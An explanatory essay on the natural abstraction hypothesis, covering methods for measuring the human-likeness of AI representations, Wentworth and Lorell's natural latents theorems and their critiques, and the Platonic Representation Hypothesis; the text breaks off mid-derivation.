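# What trends in the human-likeness of AI representations imply for the natural abstraction hypothesis

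## The hypothesis, its three claims and how human-likeness is measured

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world supports compact summaries of its parts, that many different kinds of learner find roughly the same summaries, and that everyday human concepts such as tree, car and person are among them. It matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People value trees and other people, and hardly ever the positions of particular atoms, so a machine that is to act on human values needs some internal representation of the things people value. If the hypothesis is true, ordinary training supplies most of that representation. Otherwise, an AI system could be highly capable and still divide the world into categories that no person would recognise.

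Researchers can partly check the hypothesis by comparing the numbers they read inside a neural network with what they infer about human minds from people's judgments or brain scans. How much this can settle depends on which part of the hypothesis they test and how they make the comparison.

### Representations, abstractions and concepts

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input in a model or brain. When an image-recognition network processes a photograph of a dog, each layer produces a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. Researchers usually compare the lists from a layer near the end. In a brain, the representation is the activity of a great many neurons, which nobody can record in full.

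An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail and keeps what matters for predicting things elsewhere. The stock example is a metal gear, which has a vast number of atoms and would take several numbers per atom to describe fully. But predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do takes only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. A water bottle needs a few more, about six for its position and orientation and a handful for the lid.

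A concept is an abstraction that a mind thinks with, usually one for which people have a word. The gear's angle is an abstraction because it summarises the gear, and it would do so even if nobody had ever thought about gears. It becomes a concept once an engineer reasons with it. The engineer's brain has a representation of the angle if some pattern of activity there tracks it, and a network that learned from films of gearboxes might have one too.

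### The three claims

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* and divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in day-to-day thought and language.
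- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" refers to separation in a web of causes, which is often distance in space or time. Most information about what the gear's atoms are doing never reaches the far end of the gearbox in usable form.

Wentworth proposed a different experiment for each claim. The test of abstractability was to simulate a realistic system in fine detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts of it is low-dimensional. The test of human-compatibility was to run the same kind of simulation and check whether a person would recognise the resulting summaries. The test of convergence was to train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then search the trained system for them. Wentworth saw the first two claims as empirical and the third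 as closer to mathematics, ideally settled by theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments. The tools for this work did not exist in 2021. The long-term aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could take any environment and output its abstractions in a standard format.

Comparing trained networks with people is easier than any of these tests because it skips the hard step of working out what the world's natural summaries are, but skipping that step limits what the results can show.

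The 2021 wording at one point makes the very strong claim that the low-dimensional summaries are exactly the concepts that humans typically use. In a shorter statement, Wentworth claims only that most human concepts work this way. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he also allowed that some human concepts may miss the natural boundaries. The host, Daniel Filan, brought up whales, which some older texts class as fish, but Wentworth did not accept this as a miss. On this view, words name clusters of similar things, and a whale sits at the edge of two because its body shape puts it near the fish while its metabolism and genome put it with the mammals. If a word really missed the natural boundaries, people who used it would keep misunderstanding one another.

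The wording is also vague about which agents are supposed to converge. When Filan asked about this, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address it. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can always say that a learner that doesn't converge is outside the class.

### How the claims come apart

It is easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for all three, yet each could hold while the others fail.

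Abstractability could hold without convergence, because the world could compress well and learners could still need different summaries of it. A gear has an angle, a temperature and a degree of wear. A learner that predicts motion needs the angle, and a learner that predicts when the grease will break down needs the temperature. If every learner's task called for a different summary, human concepts would be one selection among many.

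Human-compatibility could hold even if most of the world resists compression, provided that the few systems with compact summaries were the ones people have words for. Machines might still not use those summaries at all. Wentworth told AXRP that good performance alone would not require them to. A system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and behave optimally with apparent noise in between. Wentworth expects the pressure to use the summaries to come from robustness, because selection tends to favour solutions that keep working when the data or the system's parameters change a little.

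Networks could converge because they are trained in similar ways, rather than because of the structure of the world, and similar training could also give them the same mistakes. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey covering cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, notes that different deep networks end up highly similar unless their builders deliberately encourage diversity, because training tends to lead them to similar solutions.

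These cases reflect a distinction between matching the structure of the world and matching human concepts. The constellation Orion is a human concept with almost no physical structure behind it, since its stars lie at very different distances from Earth and only look like neighbours. A model that learned from star charts would represent Orion as a unit, which matches the human concept but little in the physical arrangement of the stars. A model that learned about animals from their genomes would put the whale next to the hippopotamus and far from the shark. That is correct about descent, but a person sorting photographs by appearance would put the whale with the shark.

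Human-likeness scores measure only agreement with people. Treating a high score as evidence about the world's structure means assuming that human concepts follow that structure. That assumption is human-compatibility, one of the claims under test.

### A unique set or a limited stock

The word "same" in the convergence claim can be read in two ways. The stronger reading is that there is a unique set of natural abstractions, and every sufficiently capable learner, human or not, ends up with it. The weaker reading is that there is a limited number of useful abstractions, and each learner acquires the ones that suit its data and tasks. Under this reading, the number is small enough that a capable machine will probably learn many of the ones humans use.

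Even the weaker reading excludes a continuous range of equally good blends, such as the gear's angle multiplied by some arbitrary power of its temperature. If such a range existed, two learners could differ slightly in every concept, and neither could work out from a few examples what the other meant.

Wentworth's favourite evidence is that a baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that learning the right one by brute force would take about two to the power of a million examples, by the rough count he gave on AXRP. So the baby must start with a much narrower range of candidate concepts. This is a good argument that the range is narrow, but it doesn't show why. A quirk that all human brains share would explain the baby's success as well as a fact about apples would.

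A lasting disagreement between two capable learners with the same material would be a serious problem for the unique-set reading. Such disagreement is ordinary under the limited-stock reading, which would instead be challenged by a capable learner whose concepts turned up nowhere else and could not be acquired by people even with help. This makes the limited-stock reading easier to believe but also harder to refute. Wentworth's 2021 statement sounds more like the unique-set reading, while the treatment of whales, with overlapping categories that each serve some purposes, sounds more like the limited-stock one.

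### Comparing a network with a person

Human-likeness is how closely a model's representations match those inferred from human judgments or brain activity. Researchers usually call this "representational alignment", which is easily confused with the alignment of an AI system's goals.

One network may encode a dog in several hundred numbers and another in several thousand, while a brain scan yields readings from thousands of small volumes of tissue. No entry in one list corresponds to any particular entry in another, so researchers either compare the relations among items or fit a translation from one list to the other.

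Similarity matrices take the first route. The researcher presents the same $n$ images to both systems and, within each system, computes how different the activity patterns are for every pair of images. A common choice is one minus the correlation between the two patterns:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers for image $i$. The result for each system is a table with $n(n-1)/2$ distinct entries, so 100 images give 4,950. The researcher then correlates the two tables, entry against entry. As a worked case, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a 2008 comparison of macaques and people who viewed the same pictures of objects. Electrodes recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and a scanner recorded from the same region in humans. The tables made the two comparable although no electrode matched any spot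 in the scan.

Suppose a person's dissimilarities are 0.1 for dog and wolf, 0.8 for dog and truck, and 0.9 for wolf and truck, and a model's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. A rank correlation compares only the order of the numbers, which is the same here, so the score is a perfect 1. A high score therefore shows that the two systems arrange these particular items in much the same way relative to each other, but not that they use the same features to do so. In everyday photographs, many features occur together. If every animal in the set is furry and every vehicle is shiny, a system that compares textures and a system that compares kinds of object will produce nearly the same table. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the choice of images can change the result dramatically for this reason.

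They also warn about centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular related method that measures the normalised overlap between two tables of similarities. Different research groups estimate its main component with different formulas, and the choice can change the score considerably, so CKA scores from two papers may not be comparable.

In the odd-one-out task, people see three images and pick the one least like the other two. Most of the work on images uses a public collection called THINGS. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that THINGS holds 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people to images of 1,854 natural objects. Those objects form about a billion possible triplets, so the responses cover less than half of one per cent of them.

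A network makes no choices of this kind, so researchers derive them. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) they took the activity in a network's last layer but one and multiplied the lists for each pair of images together, entry by entry, to get a similarity:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j$$

The network's odd one out is the image left over from the most similar pair. For dog, wolf and truck, it is the truck if the dog and wolf are the most similar pair. Odd-one-out accuracy is the fraction of triplets on which the network's odd one out matches the human choice, and guessing would match one time in three. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that accuracy is generally higher with cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the activity and ignores its overall size, than with the plain product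 above.

"Accuracy" is a slightly misleading name. As *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, no triplet has a correct answer, and different people may answer the same one differently. This disagreement puts the realistic ceiling well below 100 per cent. If 60 per cent of people choose the truck and 40 per cent the wolf, a model that always gives one answer can match at most 60 per cent of responses.

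A high odd-one-out score shows that a model ranks the similarities among these objects much as humans do, but not how it arrives at that ranking. Muttenthaler and colleagues use the analogy of quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting algorithms that produce identical output by different procedures.

A low score is ambiguous too. The network may lack a feature that people use, or it may have the feature and give it too little weight. One way to tell is to fit a linear map on top of the frozen network, so that the similarity becomes

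$$s_{ij} = (Wx_i + b)^\top (Wx_j + b)$$

where the matrix $W$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, and to see whether the score improves on triplets that played no part in the fitting. Most of the computer-vision models in the 2022 work scored low as they stood, and a map of this sort narrowed the gap. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* took the idea further in 2024 with a transformation that also reproduces how uncertain people are about each triplet. So at least part of what had looked like missing human concepts was a difference in feature weighting.

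The 2022 work also checked whether networks do badly at odd-one-out tests simply because the format is strange. It used a second triplet test, built from a set of small labelled photographs called CIFAR-100, in which the broad category labels determine the right answer. Networks that were better at ImageNet, then the standard test of labelling photographs, were also better at this test, with a correlation of 0.70. ImageNet accuracy was much more weakly linked to agreement with human choices, so the format was evidently not the problem. At least in the image models of that period, sorting things by their labels was a different skill from judging similarity as humans do.

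Studies that predict brain activity take the second route and fit a translation. Researchers scan volunteers who are looking at images, or record from the neurons of an animal doing the same, then fit a linear regression to predict each reading from the model's representation of the same image. The score is how well the regression predicts responses to images not used in the fitting. Testing on new images is essential because, with enough numbers on each side, some flexible function will map almost any representation onto almost any other, and even linear regression can fit too easily.

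A high regression score shows that the model's representation contains information about whatever the brain region responds to, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but it doesn't show that the two are organised alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example that can help explain why two studies disagree. In it, one system devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, while another does the reverse. Regression scores the two as identical, since either signal can be recovered from either system. Similarity matrices show them as very different, since most of the activity in one carries A and most of the activity in the other carries B. Both results are correct, because regression measures which information is present and similarity matrices measure which information dominates. Regression scores also depend on which system is used to predict the other.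 A model that contains everything a brain region does, and much more, may predict the region well without being well predicted by it.

Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at close quarters. For each item $i$, the researcher lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in system A and its $k$ nearest in system B, counts how many appear on both lists, and averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

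With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated systems would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance, so a score of 20 per cent would be far above chance. Some researchers use a local form of CKA for a similar purpose. A high score shows that the two systems agree on which items are close together, but it reveals little about the larger layout. Both may place a spaniel among other spaniels, while one places dogs near wolves and the other places them near sofas because dogs and sofas appear together in so many photographs. When both systems are AI models, as is common, even a perfect score is evidence about convergence but not about human-compatibility, because the comparison uses no human data.

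### The puzzle

Together, the claims predict that AI systems should become more human-like as they become more capable, because capable learners should converge on representations that include the concepts people use. The training objective, the quantity that training improves, should make little difference in the end, whether it is correct labels, next-word prediction or matching images to captions. Researchers often find otherwise. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite an early report, from 2021, that object-recognition models with better performance often agreed less well with human judgments. Later work has found that human-likeness rises in some models and levels off or falls in others, depending on the objective. Yet the same models keep getting better at predicting and classifying the world that human concepts are supposed to summarise.

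## The case that the world itself fixes the concepts

Wentworth's case for the hypothesis starts from the physics behind the gearbox example. Most detail about a system never affects distant things, so a learner that has to predict or influence those things has little use for that detail. The little information that does reach them is the same for every learner, whatever its design or training. If minds build their concepts from this information, the world largely determines those concepts before any learning starts.

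### What survives a long chain of causes

On AXRP, Wentworth used billiards to show how detail disappears. The balls bounce around the table without losing energy, and each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction. Thirty doublings multiply an error by about a billion, so an initial error of a nanometre grows to about a metre after thirty collisions. Nobody can measure the balls well enough to predict where they will be by then. But their total energy doesn't change, so an hour later it is still predictable, as is the number of balls, but almost nothing else is.

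Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this to any world in which things directly affect only their neighbours. If a gear sits inside nested shells, its influence has to cross every shell on the way out. Each shell can hold no more information about the gear than the shell before it, and the amount cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough out, the remaining information passes from shell to shell almost perfectly, because noise has already removed the rest.

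The shells don't have to be spheres, and different directions can carry different information. If an antenna on a house beams out an episode of *The Simpsons*, only the air in the beam contains the episode. Action is limited in the same way as prediction, because an agent can affect a distant thing only through the information that reaches it. Wentworth therefore expects agents with distant goals to care about these summaries too.

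This is a good explanation of why there is so little to learn about faraway things, but it doesn't yet explain why two learners should divide what they learn in the same way. Two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal parts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Both might forecast the gearbox perfectly while one tracks the gear's angle and the other tracks a complicated combination of quantities that gives the same forecasts.

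### Two agents with the same predictions

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is about when an agent can be sure that another agent's internal variables contain its own, however strange the other agent's model may be.

Their set-up has two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These could be two pieces of one gear, or the same room on two days. Each agent builds a probabilistic model with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain the observations. Alice's latent is $\Lambda_A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda_B$. The two latents can look different, but the theorem assumes two things about the models.

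The agents must agree on their predictions, meaning that they assign the same probability to every combination of observations:

$$P_A(X_1, X_2) = P_B(X_1, X_2)$$

And each agent's latent must account for all the dependence between the two parts, a condition called mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Someone who already knows $\Lambda$ cannot predict $X_2$ any better by seeing $X_1$. The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls in this sense. Early rolls help a gambler predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so a gambler who knew the bias could ignore them.

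Redundancy is a further condition, which a latent may or may not meet. A latent is redundant if an observer could work it out from any one part alone:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the latent is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which nearly any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals. When $\epsilon$ is zero, each part determines the latent completely.

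A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Mediation favors including more information, while redundancy favors including less. A full list of the atoms in $X_1$ mediates perfectly, but nobody could reconstruct it from $X_2$. A constant is perfectly redundant because it can be worked out from either part, but it explains none of the connection between them. A natural latent has to contain enough to explain the whole connection and nothing that only one part reveals.

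### Why the translation has to exist

The main step is a theorem that any mediator determines any redundant variable. In the exact case, let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and $\Lambda'$ a redundant variable. An observer can compute $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two results always match. When $\Lambda$ is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two results are independent too. But two quantities that are independent and always equal cannot vary. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

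*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* explains the same idea in terms of shared information. A mediator contains essentially everything that the two parts have in common, and a redundant variable contains only what they have in common, so the mediator must contain the redundant variable.

The result degrades gently when the conditions hold only roughly. If the mediation condition has an error of $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and each redundancy condition an error of at most $\epsilon_{red}$, then for two parts

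$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. It is then redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. This argument doesn't depend on how Bob's model works internally. Bob could be a person from another culture, a neural network or a physicist with a theory that nobody has thought of yet, and his latent would still determine Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, Alice's latent also determines Bob's, so the two are the same variable under different labels.

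No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob may use any latent that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ itself is an odd choice but a valid one, because once it is known, it has no remaining uncertainty that could depend on $X_2$. So if Alice's latent is recoverable from every latent Bob might use, it must be recoverable from $X_1$ and, by the same reasoning, from $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

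A reader commenting on the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the word "every" matters, because Alice's latent might pass the test by luck against one particular Bob even if it isn't natural. Another reader added that Alice's latent has to be a mediator from the start, since otherwise a constant would pass.

The theorem concerns translation and does not establish convergence, because a learner might never use the natural latent even if its model contains the information. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect that many learners will use it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so computing it helps a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so tracking it helps a system that must cope with the loss of any single input. Both reasons are plausible and describe pressures that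 real networks face, but neither is a proof of convergence.

### A coin and a gas

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the first theorem with a coin example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is a nearly redundant variable. Carol can compute it exactly from the first batch, and she can usually guess it from the second, because a coin that lands mostly heads in one batch will probably do so in the other. When she sees only the second batch, her remaining uncertainty about the median is about 0.058 bits, averaged over the possible biases.

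A rough calculation gives about the same number. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch predicts the first median poorly only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens around 6 per cent of the time. In those cases the first median is close to a fair coin toss and carries about one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty across all cases is about 0.06 bits.

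Putting the figures into the bound gives

$$H(\text{median} \mid \text{bias}) \le 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

So the bias almost determines the median, as the theorem requires. The bound is also slightly loose because it counts the larger redundancy error twice, even though Carol can read the median off the first batch without error. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058.

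The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If Carol knows only that heads won the first batch, she can still learn a lot about the second by finding out that heads won the first by 900 to 100. The bias is a better candidate, since either batch yields a good estimate of it and it explains all the dependence between them. Grouping the flips into large batches is important because a single flip provides little information about the bias, and because Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds get worse as the number of separate parts grows.

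Temperature is their standard physical example. A gas in equilibrium in a closed container can be divided into chunks that are each tiny compared with the container but still hold a huge number of molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the gas's temperature, so temperature is redundant across chunks. Chaotic collisions scramble all other information, so distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known, which means temperature also mediates between them. Any agent that explains why one end of the container resembles the other must include the temperature in its explanation, even if it has no word for it.

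### When there is nothing to translate

The theorem applies only if a natural latent exists, and many systems have none. An exact natural latent is a quantity that can be known with certainty from either part alone, and the parts must be independent once that quantity is fixed. Very few natural systems meet both conditions exactly.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, gives an example of how fragile the exact condition is. Alice and Bob each hold a copy of the same random bit, so they share one bit and both can name it. If noise replaces Bob's copy with a fresh random bit 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the amount that both can extract with certainty falls from one bit to zero. Working separately from their own copies, they can be certain of giving the same answer only if that answer is a constant.

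The post connects this to two measures from the 1970s. The Gács–Körner common information is the most that both parties can extract with certainty, and the Wyner common information is the least that a variable must contain to explain all the dependence. Mutual information, the ordinary measure of statistical sharing, is at least the first and at most the second. If Bob's copy is wrong ten per cent of the time, the Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and the Wyner common information is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

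In the comments, the post's author gives the example of two cameras in a room with an elephant. Alice's camera shows the front and Bob's shows the back. A viewer can infer a great deal about one picture from the other, but the only description certain to come out the same from both is a constant, which is the same whatever the pictures show. Fully explaining why the pictures agree may require knowing the elephant's exact position and posture, including details that neither camera shows.

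Approximate natural latents are therefore the ones that matter, and the question is how good the approximation can be. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents*, by the same author, answers this for variables with a joint bell-curve distribution, where the algebra can be solved exactly. Such systems have no exact natural latents except trivial ones. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) shows that even when the two views are almost identical, a latent that explains everything they share still contains at least half a bit of information that one view alone does not provide.

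A shortfall of half a bit is small when the two views are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.999 they share about 4.5 bits, and that total grows without limit as the correlation approaches one, while the shortfall stays at half a bit. The approximation can therefore be good for strongly connected parts of the world, but weakly connected parts may have no shared concept worth naming. The author acknowledges that the real world is not jointly Gaussian, so these figures may not apply to it.

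The approximate theory also had a technical gap. An older version of the conditions let a latent contain random noise of its own, whereas the 2025 theorem requires the observations to determine the latent. The older version covers more systems, but its guarantees are weaker. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent of the older kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but they then found a fatal flaw in the proof. A new proof came out in August 2026, as a sequel to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It makes the strict conditions look much less restrictive.

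### When the agents only nearly agree

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which people and machines never will. Assuming only similar predictions would not guarantee similar natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell showed with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Their example is a communication channel that carries a million bits. Alice is nearly certain that the channel works and the output copies the input. Bob is nearly certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, roughly one in a million billion. Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth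 of a bit.

How much this damages the case depends on whether a gap of 50 bits is small. It is small next to a million, but Alice and Bob hold opposite beliefs about whether the channel works at all, and each would need overwhelming evidence to switch. Several readers argued in the comments that nobody should expect agents who disagree this sharply about the world to share concepts. A person and a network that have both seen a lot of ordinary life probably don't disagree this sharply about trees or other everyday objects, but they might on subjects where the machine has learned something that overturns what people believe.

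The post also offers a partial repair, which is to construct natural latents by resampling, a standard method that draws a fresh copy of each part given all the others. If both agents do this in the channel example, they disagree by only about 100 bits about what each value of the latent implies for the channel. Wentworth and Lorell later extended this to a general bound, which they call mediocre. The bound gets looser as the number of variables grows.

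The same issue came up in the comments on the forum version of *Natural Latents*. A reader suggested that if a superintelligence were not much better than humanity at predicting some part of reality, some of its concepts for that part would have to map approximately onto human concepts. The authors replied that this is correct if the theorems still hold when agreement is only approximate, which they don't always. A variant based on algorithmic information theory avoids the problem, and there may be other ways around it.

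### The 2023 critique

In 2023, three AI safety researchers, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, reviewed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, wrote out formal proofs of two of its theorems and listed what they thought was missing. They thought the subject was important but that Wentworth was far too optimistic about the state of the theory. Wentworth accepted most of their points.

Wentworth resisted the objection about the choice of variables. Every version of the theory starts by dividing a system into parts, and a different division can give different abstractions. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their two positions then contain a redundant fact, because either one shows which side both particles are on. There may be no such redundancy if the system is described by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and physicists use both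 descriptions. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up, since causes act locally and no learner's senses will naturally blend five distant patches of space. One critic answered that a centre of mass seems a perfectly reasonable variable even though it combines the positions of many particles.

The 2025 theorem does not settle this dispute, because it assumes that Alice and Bob divide the observations in the same way. Locality is a good reason to expect rough agreement between two learners that move around in space with eyes or cameras, but a weaker one when one learner sees the world and the other receives only text.

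Another complaint was that the telephone theorem describes what information survives at unlimited distance, while people use concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but that information is lost in noise before it can reach another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had proved harder than expected. The theory has clearly improved on this point. In a later post, also titled *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell presented a framework that they said handled approximation well, unlike earlier work. The 2025 theorem has explicit error terms and needs no infinite limit.

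The critics had also wondered whether levels of abstraction are separate or shade into one another. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* suggests that they are separate in its simple case, because as two observers move apart, their shared concepts lose whole components one at a time. If something similar holds more generally, it would help explain why words pick out fairly distinct things.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also noticed that no theorem showed the surviving summaries to be small. The abstractability claim is that they are small, and Wentworth had described it as more or less proven. In reply, he called that description overexcited. Perfectly conserved information isn't low-dimensional in general, though experience with physics had suggested it would be. The claim is still very plausible for gears and gases, where examples support it better than the mathematics does.

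The most awkward objection for anyone who studies neural networks is that the theory deals in information and ignores how a system encodes it. A good cipher preserves all the information in a message, so the theory treats the scrambled text and the plain text as equivalent, even though nobody without the key can read the scrambled one. Wentworth agreed completely and was working mainly on encoding at the time. The 2025 result has the same gap. It shows that some function maps Bob's latent to Alice's, but that function could be far too hard to find or compute.

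Finally, the critics worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth mentioned some fairly simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and replied that for the details still unsettled, it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. Three years later, little had changed. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* describes a mature programme, in which theorems lead to predictions and predictions to experiments, but concedes that this mostly hasn't happened yet. The *Natural Latents* discussion includes a warning that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused.

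### From shared latents to human concepts

The theorem does not mention people, so getting from natural latents to human-compatibility requires a further premise, that human words usually refer to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue that speakers who want to understand one another would do well to attach words to natural latents, because those are the variables a listener is guaranteed to have. Their argument fits the speed at which babies learn words, and it is the theory's best link between the mathematics and everyday language.

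Some human concepts do not fit the framework. On AXRP, Wentworth said that it cannot handle mathematical ideas such as groups and fields, although these are about as natural as abstractions get. Even the number three is a problem, because a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three things, but nobody can infer "three" from the rug alone. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents* raised another difficulty, which is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors provide far too little information to determine. What another person feels is an example. Whether human values as a whole are natural abstractions is a separate and harder question.

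### What this view predicts

If Alice is a person and Bob is a neural network, the theorem doesn't apply while the network predicts much worse than the person, and the network's concepts may be crude. As its predictions about some part of the world approach human ones, any human concept that is a natural latent there should become recoverable from the variables the network uses to explain its data. Human-likeness should therefore rise with capability. The training objective should matter little, as long as it makes the network model the same things people observe, divided in roughly the same way.

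Once networks surpass the human level, the guarantee holds only where people already predicted well. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity but still lets us recover it wherever Newton's predictions were good. Similarly, a network that knows far more about animals than people do should still contain the concept "dog", along with many finer distinctions. For such concepts, human-likeness should level off at a high value. In areas where the network predicts far better than anyone, its concepts could differ from human ones without contradicting the theorem.

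If the prediction is right, fitted maps are also a better measure of human-likeness than raw similarity scores, because Bob's latent has to contain Alice's but may contain much more. On this view, a more capable network's raw similarity to people could fall while it still held their concepts intact. A fitted map can also miss information if it is linear and the network stores that information nonlinearly. It would be much harder to explain why even a flexible map recovered less and less of the human concepts as a network grew more capable, if the network also predicted ordinary objects as well as people do.

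## The case that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world

The theorem about natural latents shows when one learner's variables must contain another's, but it does not imply that the two will organize the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further, proposing that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality as they become more capable. If so, how similar two items are in one network's representations should increasingly match how similar they are in another's.

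The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. Training data correspond to the shadows. A photograph of a dog on a beach is one projection of a scene, and a sentence describing the dog is another. Vision and language models are trained only on such projections, but the same events produced both kinds of data, so both models should converge towards a shared representation of those events.

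The original evidence came from comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model with its ten nearest neighbours in another. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models this way on photographs of places and found that the models that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied much more. They also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether each image had the same neighbours as its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

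The highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. The language models in that comparison date from 2022 and 2023, and later work has tested whether the trend continues in newer ones.

### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that general models have to do many tasks, and fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on the shape of the ears. If it also has to determine breed, posture and distance, most shortcuts stop working. Predicting the next word counts as many tasks because text covers many subjects.

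Network capacity also affects convergence. If an objective has a best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and different small networks will learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. But this makes networks with different objectives converge only if those objectives have similar best representations, which is much of what the hypothesis is meant to establish.

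The third pressure is a bias towards simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, even when they are large enough to fit it in many complicated ways, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency strengthens with size.

A small experiment in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why this last pressure may be needed. It used linear autoencoders, very simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Two such networks can produce identical output from differently stretched internal representations, because the final layer undoes the stretching. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed on neighbours or distances to within a preset tolerance, however much data they had. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, they agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. In larger image networks,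 though, runs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

All three pressures plausibly shrink the range of solutions, but several families of solutions could remain instead of one, and they need not be human-like. Huh and colleagues also limit the argument to systems that do many tasks, and accept that a program for predicting protein structures and one for driving a car may have little in common.

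### Why similarity should come to match co-occurrence

The central derivation describes what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, each of which can be observed in different ways, for example as a picture or a sentence. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish positive pairs, whose two observations occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, whose two observations were drawn independently from any time.

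It does this by giving each observation $x$ a list of numbers $f(x)$ and using the product of two lists as a score. The ideal score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. If a fraction $p$ of the training pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives those odds as

$$\frac{p\,P(x_a,x_b)}{(1-p)\,P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}$$

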